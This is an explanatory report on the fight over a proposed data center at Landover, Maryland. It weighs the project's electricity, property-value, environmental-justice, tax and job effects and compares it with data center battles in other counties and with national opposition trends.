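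However, some costs do depend on location. An 820 MW customer would need substations and power lines nearby, and local customers could end up paying part of the bill. Congested power lines can also make capacity more expensive in one area, and a data center there can make this worse. In the July 2024 auction, the price in Baltimore Gas and Electric's territory, which includes northern Prince George's, was $466.35 per megawatt-day, far above the price in most of the region. A county ban protects residents from these costs, and bans in enough counties across several states might also slow the growth in regional demand.

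Maryland has tried to make large customers pay more of their own costs through a 2025 energy law and the 2026 Utility RELIEF Act. The 2025 law requires utilities to create separate rates for these customers, subject to the Public Service Commission's approval, according to News From The States. Such rates can make a data center pay for its own substation, or keep paying if it uses less power than it reserved, but they cannot stop it from raising the auction price that everyone pays.

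The industry has two replies to concerns about bills. The simpler one, from a real estate executive in *Maryland’s new energy law intertwines with data center boom* (2026), is that Virginia has far more data centers than Maryland but lower electricity rates. This is true, but it doesn't show that data centers don't raise bills. Virginia's largest utility owns many of its power plants, which partly protects its customers from auction prices, while Maryland's utilities buy most of their power on the market. Virginia's audit commission also expected data centers to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040, not counting inflation.

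The better reply is that a large customer can help pay for existing power lines, leaving less for everyone else to pay. Supporting this, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand had grown quickly over the previous five years. The argument holds while a grid has spare capacity, but PJM ran short of capacity in its December 2025 auction, so for now it doesn't fit Maryland well.

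Higher bills would hurt some people much more than others. The NAACP reports that 15 percent of Maryland households spend more than 6 percent of their income on energy, the federal government's limit for what is affordable. Many people in the county also depend on medical equipment at home, so they cannot easily cut their electricity use.

### Property values

Frazier McCollum's petition warned that the data center would lower property values. But researchers at George Mason University reported in 2025 that homes closer to data centers in northern Virginia had not sold for less than similar homes farther away.

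This evidence is weaker than it seems because developers put data centers near highways, fiber-optic cables and business districts, which also attract home buyers. A convenient location could hide a drop in home values caused by the building. A study of average prices could also miss a large drop for the few houses right next to the fans.

The effect on home prices also depends on what would otherwise be on the land. A data center might not lower the value of homes near Landover any more than the lot has by sitting empty for 20 years. Prices would probably be higher with the shops and restaurants that many residents wanted. Unlike owners, renters might benefit if the project made the area less pleasant, because their rents might fall, but they would have to put up with the noise.

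### The task force and the People's Report

The county's task force wrote in November 2025 that the economic and community benefits of data centers "outweigh the negative consequences that may result, such as increased electricity rates." Four months later, the NAACP published a reply written with researchers and lawyers from several universities. The NAACP argued that the task force had overlooked combined effects on air, energy, water and civil rights, and that the county should not proceed on the task force's recommendations.

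The task force held eight meetings, heard from more than a dozen experts, and toured data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, and Frederick County. More than 600 people attended its four community meetings, where residents consistently named environmental effects, including energy use and water demand, as their top concern. Several of the task force's 14 recommendations addressed these effects.

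But the report's claims about the benefits were stronger than its evidence allowed. Its introduction describes research on environmental effects as "limited at best" and often based on information that is inaccurate or not public. That could justify a cautious trial or a delay, but not a general conclusion that the benefits outweigh the harms, especially when nobody had yet specified how a project like Landover would cool its computers.

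The task force's membership may have contributed to this. It included three utility representatives, two union representatives, and several people from development and business groups. It also included an environmental scientist from the University of Maryland and Staci Hartwell of the South County Environmental Justice Coalition. The member list includes nobody from the county health department. A resident quoted by the NAACP was wrong to call it "a lie" that the task force had an environmental organization on it, since Hartwell's group was represented.

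The People's Report, which calls itself an independent assessment, was independent of the county but had ties to the campaign. Its acknowledgments list Hartwell as a strategic advisor and also name Frazier McCollum. These ties don't make its evidence wrong, and much of it comes from government data and published research. But they help explain why the report says so little about findings that favor data centers, such as how seldom backup generators run.

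The NAACP's most useful demand is that developers disclose daily and annual water use, the cooling system, the contents of the blowdown, and records of generator tests. With that information, the county could answer most of the questions about air and water at Landover. Residents and officials otherwise have to argue from the best and worst data centers elsewhere.

In its *End of Session Data Center Policy Review* (2026), the Data Center Alliance of Maryland, the industry's lobbying group, counts nearly 30 bills aimed at the industry in the 2026 session and calls them damaging to "a responsible data center industry" that could greatly benefit the state. The alliance is right that many uncoordinated rules could drive away good projects along with bad ones, but having to disclose water use would cost a responsible operator very little.

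### The state study

The legislature had already ordered a study that could have informed both sides. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025) assigned the environmental effects of data centers to the Department of the Environment, the energy effects to the Maryland Energy Administration, and the economic effects to the University of Maryland's business school. Legislative staff were to combine the three parts by September 1, 2026. The legislature's analysts expected the work to cost about $502,000.

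Moore vetoed the bill, and legislators overrode the veto in December 2025. In the debate, Senator Sydnor complained that the benefits of data centers were "only for the wealthy" while everyone else shared the costs, News From The States reported.

The county's task force therefore reached its conclusions about nine months before the state study was due. On a related point, the NAACP criticized the legislature for funding research without pausing approvals until the results came in. In Prince George's, the county's own pauses mostly solved this problem. A statewide study would also be of limited help with Landover, where the main unknowns are what equipment Lerner would choose and how far it would be from particular apartments.

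### What do the surveys show?

The NAACP surveyed "over 85" county residents. Seventy-five percent said they did not want a new AI data center in their community regardless of what it did. Sixteen percent were neutral, and fewer than 9 percent said changes to the data center might affect their view. In a separate question, 46 percent said they would not be less concerned if a data center met all their demands, and 30 percent were unsure.

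The report does not explain how respondents were recruited, beyond saying that environmental organizations, advocates and academics supported the work. They were almost certainly not a random sample, for which the margin of error on the 75 percent would be about 9 points either way. People who hear about a survey through an environmental group are more likely to already oppose a data center, and a bigger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

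Such a survey can still show what opponents care about and whether concessions might win them over. Ninety percent strongly agreed that they were worried about air quality, and 88 percent about noise. About half mentioned energy costs. The most common request was for continuous monitoring of air, soil and water, but for most respondents monitoring would not be enough. Better generators and a community fund probably would not have satisfied the campaign either.

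The NAACP also surveyed 101 Virginians, of whom 83 percent were concerned about the effect of data centers on air quality and 82 percent about noise. Only 22 percent expected long-term benefits for their local economy. Asked whether the Prince George's task force had consulted them, 90 percent disagreed or were neutral, as would be expected of people who live in another state. Nature Forward reports the 75 percent figure as covering both states, but it comes from the Prince George's survey alone.

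A University of Maryland, Baltimore County, poll is better evidence that opposition is widespread. It found that more than three-quarters of Maryland voters opposed new data centers, both in the state and in their own communities, according to CBS News' *UMBC poll finds more than 75% of Maryland voters oppose new data* (2026). The NAACP's small survey had a similar result, possibly by luck. The UMBC poll makes it harder to dismiss the Landover campaign as the work of a few activists. But it came out in September 2026, after a year of publicity about the project, so it can't show what people thought when the campaign began.

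### Is Landover already overburdened?

The environmental justice argument is that governments have long put polluting facilities in Black and low-income neighborhoods, and that a neighborhood with many sources of pollution should not get another. The argument applies even if the data center isn't unusually dirty, because a small increase in pollution can do more harm where many people already have asthma than where people are healthy and insured.

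The county figures support part of this. According to the NAACP, about 11 percent of county residents have no health insurance, compared with 6.3 percent statewide. The part of the county inside the Beltway, which includes the mall site, generally has more poverty and diesel pollution than the rest. Nature Forward reports low birth weights and high asthma rates in parts of Landover.

The site itself is a less clear case. Nature Forward found that, as of June 26, 2026, the census tract containing the mall site was "underserved" but not "overburdened" under Maryland's definitions. The state calls a tract overburdened if at least three of its environmental or health measures are worse than in 75 percent of the state's tracts, and underserved based on income, race and English proficiency. According to the NAACP, the whole county qualifies as underserved, so that label doesn't distinguish the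 tract from its neighbors.

The NAACP gives Landover a much worse rating, 0.86 out of 1 on a federal index of environmental justice, but it scored a different tract from the one that contains the site. Nature Forward found that the residential tract just to the west does count as an environmental justice community, and that scores get worse farther west, near old industrial land and mining operations. Noise and exhaust cross tract boundaries, so a decision about Landover should take account of those neighbors. It should also consider the wind, which usually blows from the west in this area and would often carry the exhaust away from them.

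The NAACP argues that approving data centers in such places could violate civil rights law even if nobody intended to discriminate. That argument is stronger as a reason for the county to be careful than as a basis for a lawsuit. Residents suing under the Constitution would have to prove intent, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties cannot sue over unequal effects alone under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money.

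In 2016, residents of Brandywine, a mostly Black community in the south of the county, filed a civil rights complaint with federal agencies over the state's approval of a gas-fired power plant. The area already had two others. Three years later, the state agencies agreed to improve how they consulted the public. The Landover campaign got more than that from the county without filing a civil rights complaint.

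## What would the county have earned, and what does it forgo?

Once finished and full of computers, Brightseat Tech Park would probably have paid Prince George's County between $14 million and $75 million a year in taxes. The range is wide because nobody has published what the computers would have been worth, or how much of the tax on them the county would have waived. The taxes would have added between 0.3 and 1.5 percent to the county's general fund, which is about $5 billion a year.

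### How the county taxes a data center

The county taxes land and buildings (real property) at $1.00 per $100 of assessed value. It taxes business equipment (personal property) at $2.50 per $100, according to the Prince George's County Spending Affordability Committee (2026), which reviews the county's budget forecasts. At these rates, the county would collect $10 million a year on buildings assessed at $1 billion and $25 million a year on equipment assessed at the same value.

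The equipment tax falls quickly, though, because computers lose value, making it less steady than the tax on buildings. Maryland's usual schedule lowers a computer's taxable value by 30 percent of its purchase price each year, down to a floor of 10 percent of that price. On computers that cost $1 billion, the operator would owe about $17.5 million in the first year, $10 million in the second and $2.5 million in each later year until it replaced them.

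### What the 2020 laws gave away

The Maryland General Assembly's *Sales and Use Tax and Personal Property Tax* (2020) exempted qualified data centers from sales tax on their equipment and let counties reduce or eliminate the property tax assessment on the same equipment.

A project can qualify for the exemption with only five jobs and $2 million or $5 million of equipment, depending on the area. The Landover project's $5 billion price is a thousand times the higher threshold. The exemption lasts up to 10 years, or 20 for an owner who invests at least $250 million, according to the Sales Tax Institute.

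State Senator Steve Hershey, one of the sponsors, argued that Maryland needed the exemption to compete with neighboring states that had used tax incentives to attract data centers. He told a committee that the sponsors were not asking to "dig into the Maryland coffers to give anything away" (Menefee, 2020, *Shore Lawmakers Get Bipartisan Support to Bring Data Firms to MD*). That is true of a data center that would otherwise have gone to Virginia, but the state loses the tax from any that would have come to Maryland anyway.

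The county passed its own law in November 2020. Prince George’s County Council's *Qualified Data Centers* (2020) set a higher bar than the state's and allowed these reductions in the taxable value of equipment:

| Minimum investment and jobs | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million and 15 jobs | Up to 100% | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |
| $50 million and 5 jobs | Up to 90% | Up to 40% | None |

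The reductions are largest when the tax on new computers is highest. In the example above, the tax on the first $1 billion of computers would total about $35 million over five years, and the county could waive all of it.

The county doesn't have to waive any taxes, and it can do so only if it finds that the data center would increase its tax revenue overall, help its economy and serve the public interest. The county executive must notify the council within 60 days of making a deal, but the law doesn't require a council vote. No one has reported that Lerner asked for a tax reduction at Landover.

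### Would repealing the state exemption help the county?

Governor Moore's September 2026 plan for data centers would reportedly repeal their sales tax exemption. At Maryland's 6 percent rate, a tenant at Landover would then owe the state $60 million in sales tax for every $1 billion it spent on computers. The county would gain directly only if it also stopped waiving its equipment tax, which it can already do.

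A repeal could also require the county to revise its tax and zoning rules. The state code defines "qualified data center" in the same section as the exemption, so if legislators deleted the whole section, those rules would need a new definition.

Moore would need the General Assembly, where a bill to repeal the exemption, HB 560, died in committee in 2026. The Utility RELIEF Act also left the exemption unchanged. The Data Center Alliance of Maryland called the exemption a "vital draw" and warned that Maryland would lose projects to its neighbors without it. The alliance has an interest in keeping the exemption, but Virginia has one too, so if Maryland ended its own, a large buyer of computers would pay more tax in Maryland than in Virginia.

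### Why do the revenue estimates differ?

Lerner promised $13.7 million a year in local tax revenue in a presentation booklet, The Daily Record reported. Iannucci estimated in 2021 that a $500 million data center would bring in $66 million over ten years, or $6.6 million a year. At the same rate, a $5 billion data center would bring in $66 million a year, nearly five times the booklet's figure.

Leaving out the computers would not fully explain the gap. If the whole $5 billion were land and buildings, the real property tax alone would be $50 million a year. A real property tax of $13.7 million implies an assessed value of $1.37 billion, a little over a quarter of the project's cost. The booklet may have counted only the land and the building shells, treated the cooling and electrical systems as equipment, and assumed that the county would waive the tax on equipment. This is the most likely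 explanation because county law allows that waiver for the first five years.

The booklet may also describe an earlier, smaller version of the campus, or only one of its five buildings. A fifth of $66 million is $13.2 million, which is close to the booklet's figure. Neither Lerner nor Iannucci has published a calculation, so public documents don't show which explanation is correct.

Iannucci's estimate must include some tax on equipment, because the tax on $500 million of buildings would total only $50 million over ten years. He evidently did not assume that the county would waive all of the equipment tax.

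The most detailed estimate is the Maryland Tech Council's *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development* (2025), a study by the consulting firm Sage Policy Group. It covers a hypothetical 800,000-square-foot, 300 MW data center in the county, which would have about the same floor area as one Landover building but nearly twice the power. Sage expected it to pay the county $19.9 million a year in taxes: $11.8 million on equipment, $8.0 million on real property and $0.1 million on income.

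A reasonable way to apply this to Landover is to scale the real property tax by floor area and the equipment tax by power. That gives about $73 million a year, much closer to Iannucci's estimate than to the booklet's.

However, Sage did not subtract any tax relief. If the county granted the maximum relief, the hypothetical center would pay about $8 million a year for its first five years, $14 million for the next five and $17 million for the five after that. The county would give up about $103 million of the $299 million it could otherwise collect over 15 years.

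| Estimate | What it covers | County tax per year | Scaled to Landover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannucci, 2021 | $500 million data center | $6.6 million | $66 million |
| Lerner's booklet | Landover campus | $13.7 million | $13.7 million |
| Maryland Tech Council, 2025 | 300 MW, no tax relief | $19.9 million | $73 million |
| The same, with maximum relief | First five years | $8.1 million | $41 million |

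The Maryland Tech Council and three union locals representing electricians, steamfitters and plumbers commissioned the study. WTOP's *What’s at stake as Prince George’s County ponders data centers?* (2025) pointed out that all four would benefit from data center construction.

The study also seems to greatly overstate the state's revenue. It expects $9.5 million a year from a charge of $0.00062 per kilowatt-hour, but a 300 MW data center running at full power all year would owe only about $1.6 million. The county figures don't depend on this estimate, and the one for the equipment tax may be too low. It implies about $470 million of taxable equipment, which is very little for 300 MW of new AI chips.

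All these estimates leave out the county's energy tax, which falls mostly on electricity and should bring in $96.5 million in fiscal year 2027. At full build-out, the campus might have used more than half as much electricity as the rest of the county. At the ordinary rate, it could have owed tens of millions of dollars a year, possibly more than the booklet's whole figure. An exemption or a lower rate may explain why nobody arguing for the project seems to have mentioned this tax.

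### How big is the county's deficit?

The $157 million deficit often cited in this debate is a forecast for a single year, not a seven-year total. The Prince George's County Spending Affordability Committee (2025) expected the annual gap to grow from $91.6 million in fiscal year 2027 to $157.9 million by 2032. Three months later, the committee cut those forecasts to $58.3 million and $84.9 million.

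These gaps are projections made before the county balances its budget, and actual results can differ a lot. Cahill reported a $171 million deficit for fiscal year 2025, but the county's unaudited figures show that revenue exceeded spending by $102.7 million that year. Braveboy's office announced in *County Executive Aisha Braveboy Unveils FY 2027 Proposed Budget* that the county had "tackled" its structural deficit.

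The booklet's $13.7 million would cover about 16 percent of the gap in the newer forecast for 2032, and Iannucci's scaled-up figure would cover about 78 percent. Even on Lerner's original schedule, the campus could not have helped much before 2032, because Sage allowed more than two years to build a single data center and five would probably have taken longer.

### The case for building

The main argument for data centers is that the county needs the money. Council member Wanika Fisher said she didn't see where the money for roof repairs would come from, though she added that she wasn't saying a data center was the answer. Ed Burroughs wants the revenue to make up for federal cuts, and Braveboy has said that data centers can help the economy if the county plans them responsibly, according to The Banner.

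About 70,000 county residents worked for federal agencies in 2024, and the budget office estimates that every 1,000 federal jobs lost cost the county $3.2 million in income tax. At that rate, the $13.7 million cited in the booklet would replace the tax from about 4,300 lost jobs.

With Six Flags closed, the county expects its admissions and amusement tax to bring in $16.0 million in fiscal year 2027, down from $18.2 million in 2024. The Commanders accounted for most of the tax's earlier growth, so their planned move could cost the county several million dollars more. Even the booklet's figure would probably cover both losses in this one tax, though it would not replace the jobs and other business tied to the park and the team.

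A data center would also broaden the tax base more than houses do. The county limits how fast the taxable value of an owner-occupied home can rise, which costs it about $140 million a year, but the limit doesn't apply to commercial property. A data center also adds no students to the county's schools. NetChoice (2020), a technology trade group, estimated that a large one in Prince George's would pay $5.6 million a year in taxes and cost the county only $193,000 in services. The estimate leaves out the costs to neighbors and electricity customers, but it is a good argument about the county's budget.

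Supporters can also cite Loudoun County, where the Prince George's County Data Center Task Force found that homeowners' property tax rate had fallen by about 30 percent in a decade. But Loudoun gets most of its data center revenue from taxing the computers, a tax Prince George's offers to waive.

Brandon Forester, an Upper Marlboro activist who works for the advocacy group MediaJustice, similarly objected in Broadband Breakfast's *Data Centers Economic Benefits Are Overstated, Advocates Say* (2026) that governments usually give tax breaks on the most valuable parts of a data center, especially the AI chips. This is a strong argument against granting the maximum relief in Prince George's, but a weaker one against data centers themselves, because the county could refuse the relief and collect the full tax.

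### How many jobs?

Construction would have created far more jobs than the finished campus. Andrew Mason, a labor superintendent at the contractor Power Solutions, told the task force that a data center needs up to 1,800 workers during construction and 75 to 100 permanent staff. Mason also said that union members from Prince George's commute every day to build data centers in Prince William County, Virginia.

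The Sage study's widely quoted figure of 4,800 construction jobs sounds much higher than Mason's but is roughly consistent with it. Sage counted a job as one position lasting a year, and about 1,400 of the 4,800 were at suppliers, restaurants and other businesses. The remaining 3,400, spread over two years, come to about 1,700 construction workers at a time. If Lerner had put up its five buildings one after another, a workforce of that size might have stayed busy for a decade. That is a serious benefit and explains why the unions care so much.

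Sage assumed one permanent employee per 8,000 square feet, with pay and benefits of nearly $100,000 a year. At that ratio, Landover would have employed about 510 people. County residents hold about a third of the jobs in the county, so perhaps 170 of the 510 would have gone to them. The number of employed county residents fell by about 8,500 in the year before the study.

These jobs would hardly affect the budget. Sage expected its data center to bring the county $104,000 a year in income tax, including the tax from jobs at other local businesses. Blegay told Cahill that she didn't think the jobs were enough to justify data centers, but that without the data centers' tax revenue the county might have to raise taxes on residents.

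Residents at the task force's meetings also doubted that the promised benefits would come. The task force itself suggested that the county's Economic Development Corporation commission a "neutral assessment" of jobs and tax revenue. That was sensible, but the same report had already concluded that the benefits outweighed the harms.

### What else could go on the site?

The county's loss depends on how the land is used instead. If it stays empty for another 20 years, the county forgoes nearly all of the tax revenue the campus would have generated, but it may lose much less if someone builds homes and shops there.

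If a developer built 3,000 apartments, about 34 to the acre, each assessed at $250,000 and rented to a household earning $80,000, the county would collect about $7.5 million in property tax and $6 million in income tax. That is roughly the amount promised in Lerner's booklet. The county's net gain would be smaller, because some tenants would move from elsewhere in Prince George's and tenants' children would need schools. Revenue from the apartments would fall well short of the higher estimates for the data center.

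Shops would employ more people per square foot than a data center. At a typical 500 square feet per worker, 250,000 square feet of stores and restaurants would employ about 500 people, roughly as many as 4.1 million square feet of data center. The pay would be much lower, but more of the jobs would be open to people without technical training.

Staci Hartwell, who suggested a development like Ridge Square in Washington, also warned that data centers could become obsolete. The computers certainly would become obsolete, and a tenant would replace them if the business were still profitable. If it weren't, the county would be left with very large buildings that have few other uses.

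The main problem with the alternatives is that Lerner has already proposed several of them and built none. Residents may prefer shops, but the county can't make a developer build them. The county could instead allow a data center on a more suitable site and collect similar revenue there. Axios' *Maryland becomes new data center battleground as demand soars* reported that some residents were already worried about a data center at the former Six Flags park.

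### Community benefit agreements

Prince George's County signed a community benefit agreement, a contract promising benefits to nearby residents, for the MGM casino at National Harbor in 2013. The agreement covered local hiring, job training and community investments, and the county set up a committee to check compliance.

The task force wanted something similar for data centers. A county law would set minimum requirements for local hiring, minority- and women-owned contractors and infrastructure, and developers would negotiate further terms for each project. Developers would publish annual compliance reports and could lose tax incentives or permits if they broke their promises. Council member Sydney Harrison has proposed a second task force to work out the county's terms.

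Other places have gotten money as well as rules from such deals. Data center developers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, must pay into a community fund every year. In West Des Moines, Microsoft paid $9 million toward a water tower, although no community benefit agreement required it. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated the limits on water use and generator tests described earlier, but many residents complained that they had too little say in the deal.

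Frazier McCollum rejects these agreements because she doubts that anyone would enforce them, and she is right that a $100,000 fine would not hurt a billion-dollar company. But the county could make its equipment tax relief conditional on complying with the agreements. For a data center like the one Sage studied, full relief would be worth $11.8 million a year, or 118 times that fine, so a company would take the threat of losing it seriously.

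However, the county would be giving up revenue to get a company to keep its promises. It would do better to make the promises a condition of approval and still collect the tax. The fall 2026 law may allow it to do both at Landover.

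## How often do local campaigns stop data centers, and do they slow AI?

Local campaigns now help stop dozens of data centers a year in the United States, though the available counts don't show how many campaigns fail. The business magazine Fortune reported in May that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. There is little sign so far that this has slowed AI. The biggest data center builders keep spending more, and they seem to have more trouble getting chips than land.

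Opponents of the Landover data center have not yet clearly won, because Lerner can still seek the council's approval. Three other Maryland fights and one in Michigan help explain why some campaigns get further than others.

### Harford County's ban

In April 2026 Bryan Cornell of Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, heard a rumor that the golf course behind his property might become a data center campus. He and a neighbor, Krissy Flatau, started a group to oppose it. Two months later the county became the first in Maryland to ban data centers (Nachman 2026, *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban*). The council voted 7–0 to prohibit them in every zoning district (WMAR, *Harford County Council unanimously votes to ban data centers*). In mid-September Harford was still the only Maryland county with a permanent ban (Bansil 2026, *How 2 political outsiders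 led the push*).

Harford County did not allow data centers before the ban either, according to WCBM's *Harford County becomes first Maryland county to ban data centers*, so the council did not revoke any approval held by the golf course's owner, Bill Vasilakopoulos. He wanted strict rules instead of a ban, and complained that the county had rushed through emergency legislation without publishing the studies behind it.

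County Executive Bob Cassilly proposed the ban in response to a call for a moratorium. He saw no point in pausing for research, because the county had already concluded that it didn't have the electricity for hyperscale data centers. That is a good reason to ban hyperscale data centers, but the ban also covers small ones. Jimmy Paquette, a resident who welcomed the restrictions, pointed out that a small telecommunications data center in the county had never caused trouble. He expected a developer to sue and a judge to ask what the county meant by "data center", according to CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*.

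### Amazon leaves Calvert County

Amazon had no facilities in Lusby, a small town in Calvert County in southern Maryland, when it advertised for a construction manager there in February 2026. Residents realized from the ad that the company wanted to build near the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, and then learned that county officials had known and kept quiet, The Banner reported. In May, Amazon submitted plans for seven buildings.

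Calvert County's commissioners voted 3–2 in April against pausing data centers, and all three in the majority lost the Republican primary in June, according to WTOP's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026). Patti Stueckler, a first-time candidate who promised "NO DATA CENTERS IN CALVERT", came first in the race for two countywide seats with 38 percent of the vote, according to Conduit Street's *Calvert County Commission Primary Election Wrap-Up* (2026). Amazon withdrew on August 4, six weeks after the primary.

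Amazon called its withdrawal a "business decision". The primary probably contributed, since the company had no approval yet and was about to face a much less friendly commission. But Amazon may have had other, undisclosed reasons, such as cost or timing. Calvert may still get a data center. Another developer, Natelli Holdings, was still pursuing a campus nearby, and Jason Scaggs, who won the other countywide nomination, objected to the secrecy but has said he is open to a data center at Calvert Cliffs.

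### Frederick County's blocked referendum

Developers bought 2,100 acres in southern Frederick County in 2021 for a campus called Quantum Frederick, and construction was well under way when the fight over expansion began. In December 2025 the county council enlarged the surrounding data center zone to about 2,600 acres, 1,000 more than its planning commission had recommended. Supporters had a reasonable defense, because the county was also closing its other industrial land to data centers, which had previously been allowed on about 5,000 acres.

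Opponents had two months to collect more than 15,000 signatures for a referendum, and they collected over 21,000, according to Stimpson's Sierra Club article *How One Maryland Community Is Fighting Data Centers and Defending Democracy* (2026). The county elections board certified the petition, but developers and landowners challenged it in court. On June 30, 2026, Maryland's highest court ordered the question kept off the November ballot.

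According to Key (2026), in *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*, the court upheld findings that the petition did not include the full and accurate text of the law and that the county charter did not allow a referendum on this kind of ordinance. The volunteers could have avoided the error in the text, but the petition would still have failed because of the charter.

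They did better in the June primary. Council president Brad Young, whom voters associated with the larger zone, finished third in a race for two nominations. The day after the ruling, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater paused new approvals until the end of the year, but the pause does not affect projects already approved. She told Nachman that the county had no mechanism for revoking approvals. That is right for buildings already going up, but Maryland law protects a project once construction is visible, not once it is approved, so Prince George's could still change the rules for Lerner.

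### Saline Township settles

Local officials' votes did not stop a data center in Saline Township, Michigan. In September 2025, the planning commission and the township board both rejected a plan to rezone 575 acres of farmland for the project, the board by 4–1. Two days later, the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued. The township settled within weeks, and construction began in November (Goldman, 2026, *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*). The $16 billion campus will serve OpenAI and Oracle.

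The lawsuit relied on Michigan's rule against "exclusionary zoning", under which a community can't completely ban a legitimate and needed land use without a good reason. Saline Township had no industrial land where a data center could go, and its lawyers doubted that the township would win. Its annual budget was about $1 million, its insurer would pay for only part of a long defense, and homeowners might have had to cover the rest. Kelly Marion, the only board member who voted for the project, said she didn't favor a data center but didn't think the township could beat the developer.

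The settlement gave the township about $14 million in community benefits, along with limits on noise, water use and expansion. It also let the project proceed without a formal rezoning, which residents could have challenged in a referendum. A neighbor, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to join the lawsuit to contest the deal, but a judge refused in February 2026, partly because her request came too late. In May, trucks were hauling dirt across the site.

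### What separates the cases?

| Place | Stage when opposition grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Landover | Land divided, no permits | On hold; needs council approval |
| Harford County | Early proposal, not allowed by zoning | Permanent ban |
| Calvert County | Plans submitted, not approved | Amazon withdrew |
| Frederick County | First buildings under construction | Construction continues; new approvals paused |
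| Saline Township | Rezoning request | Officials refused, then settled; under construction |

Opposing a project early helps, but it isn't enough. Harford and Saline both said no before a developer had any approval, and got opposite results. Approval doesn't guarantee that a developer will build, either. In Prince William County, Virginia, supervisors approved the Digital Gateway campus in 2023, a court threw out the rezoning in 2025, and a developer later dropped its plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus*. Whether a data center has already been built matters more, because none of the campaigns got a developer to tear one down.

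Local governments also differ in whether they can afford to be sued. Prince George's has a general fund of about $5 billion and its own lawyers, so a threat that frightened a township with a $1 million budget would worry it much less. State law matters too. Michigan's rule on exclusionary zoning discourages bans like Harford's, which covers every zoning district.

Elections had a clear effect in Calvert and Frederick, where officials changed their positions within weeks of the primary. Buddy Hance, one of the defeated Calvert commissioners, decided to back the pause he had opposed. In Saline, the elected board already sided with the residents, so replacing its members could not have won the lawsuit, but a resident still started a campaign to recall three of them.

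A developer's alternatives are harder to interpret. Amazon explores many locations, so it lost mainly time and planning work when it left Calvert. Related Digital had looked at four sites in Michigan and could presumably have moved too, but it fought for Saline, where existing power lines had enough spare capacity. A company is likely to fight hardest for a site with power available soon. Lerner owns the Landover site and can't move it, but its possible tenants can go elsewhere and may lose interest in a project that has to wait until 2029.

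### How do the national counts work?

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs. It found that local opposition blocked or stalled 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The average value per project fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Opponents may be taking on smaller projects, or the researchers may be finding more of them.

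Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and counted $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion, or 72 percent of the total, as delayed. Developers may still build the delayed projects. Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations in early 2026, which suggests a similar split by number of projects if its figure covers roughly the same projects as Data Center Watch's 75. Landover was delayed, although NPR called it blocked. Adding totals from several periods can also count one stalled project twice.

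The causes of delays and withdrawals are also uncertain. Data Center Watch describes local opposition as a frequent factor in delays, but a lack of power, money or customers may also contribute. Amazon's withdrawal from Calvert would count the same whether residents drove the company out or only made an unpromising site worse.

Dollar values are even more misleading because they reflect announcements rather than spending. Landover's $5 billion works out to about $6 million per megawatt, while Saline's $16 billion for 1,400 MW is more than $11 million per megawatt. Building costs probably don't differ that much between Maryland and Michigan, so the developers were likely counting different things. Related Digital had also secured financing and customers for Saline, while Lerner had named no tenant for Landover, but a total of announced dollars would weight both projects' dollars equally.

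The number of opposition groups deserves similar caution. Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing Data Center Watch, that it rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. A month earlier the magazine had printed a figure of 188. A Facebook page and a coalition of 60 organizations can each count as one group, and several groups can oppose the same project, so dividing cancellations by groups would not give a success rate. Calculating one would require a list of all contested projects, including those that went ahead, like Saline's.

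Data Center Watch also sells a presentation of its findings, so it benefits when the trend looks dramatic. Fortune's separate figures for cancellations also show the trend, so this incentive isn't a reason to dismiss it. But cancellations are a better measure of what campaigns achieve than dollar totals.

### How many moratoriums are there?

NPR, citing an investment firm, put the number of local moratoriums at about 500. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, identified only 54 in a July 29, 2026, report, according to S&P Global.

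The lower count, 54, is easier to trace, but the true number in the fall was probably well above it. Nachman reported in August that 13 Maryland counties had moratoriums. If 54 were right, Maryland would have almost a quarter of the national total with about 2 percent of the population. The same figure appears in a report from April, before many of the Maryland pauses, so the center may have relied on an older list. Thousands of towns and townships can also adopt moratoriums, and a search of news coverage would miss many of them. Still, there is no good basis for choosing 500 over, say, 200.

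The Chesapeake Climate Action Network, which opposes the projects, estimated in August that three-quarters of Maryland residents lived somewhere with a local moratorium or ban on data centers.

### The November ballot measures

CNBC counted 41 local data center measures decided by voters in 10 states on November 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other outlets counted slightly more or fewer measures but also reported only one industry win, as in Teale's *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (2026). Maryland had no measures because the court had removed Frederick's measure from the ballot.

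Voters often opposed data centers by huge margins. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent said the city council should not approve AI data centers. Results were similar in nearby states. Costello and Nissley (2026), in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, wrote that voters across the state "overwhelmingly decided to restrict huge data centers". Electricity costs and local control were among voters' main concerns, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also listed pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years.

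Some of these votes had no legal force. A Mother Jones story quoted in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) describes every measure except Harwood's as banning data centers or halting planned ones, but Joliet's was advisory, so the city council can ignore it. Four Illinois townships likewise asked voters only whether they supported data centers, and at least 74 percent in each said no.

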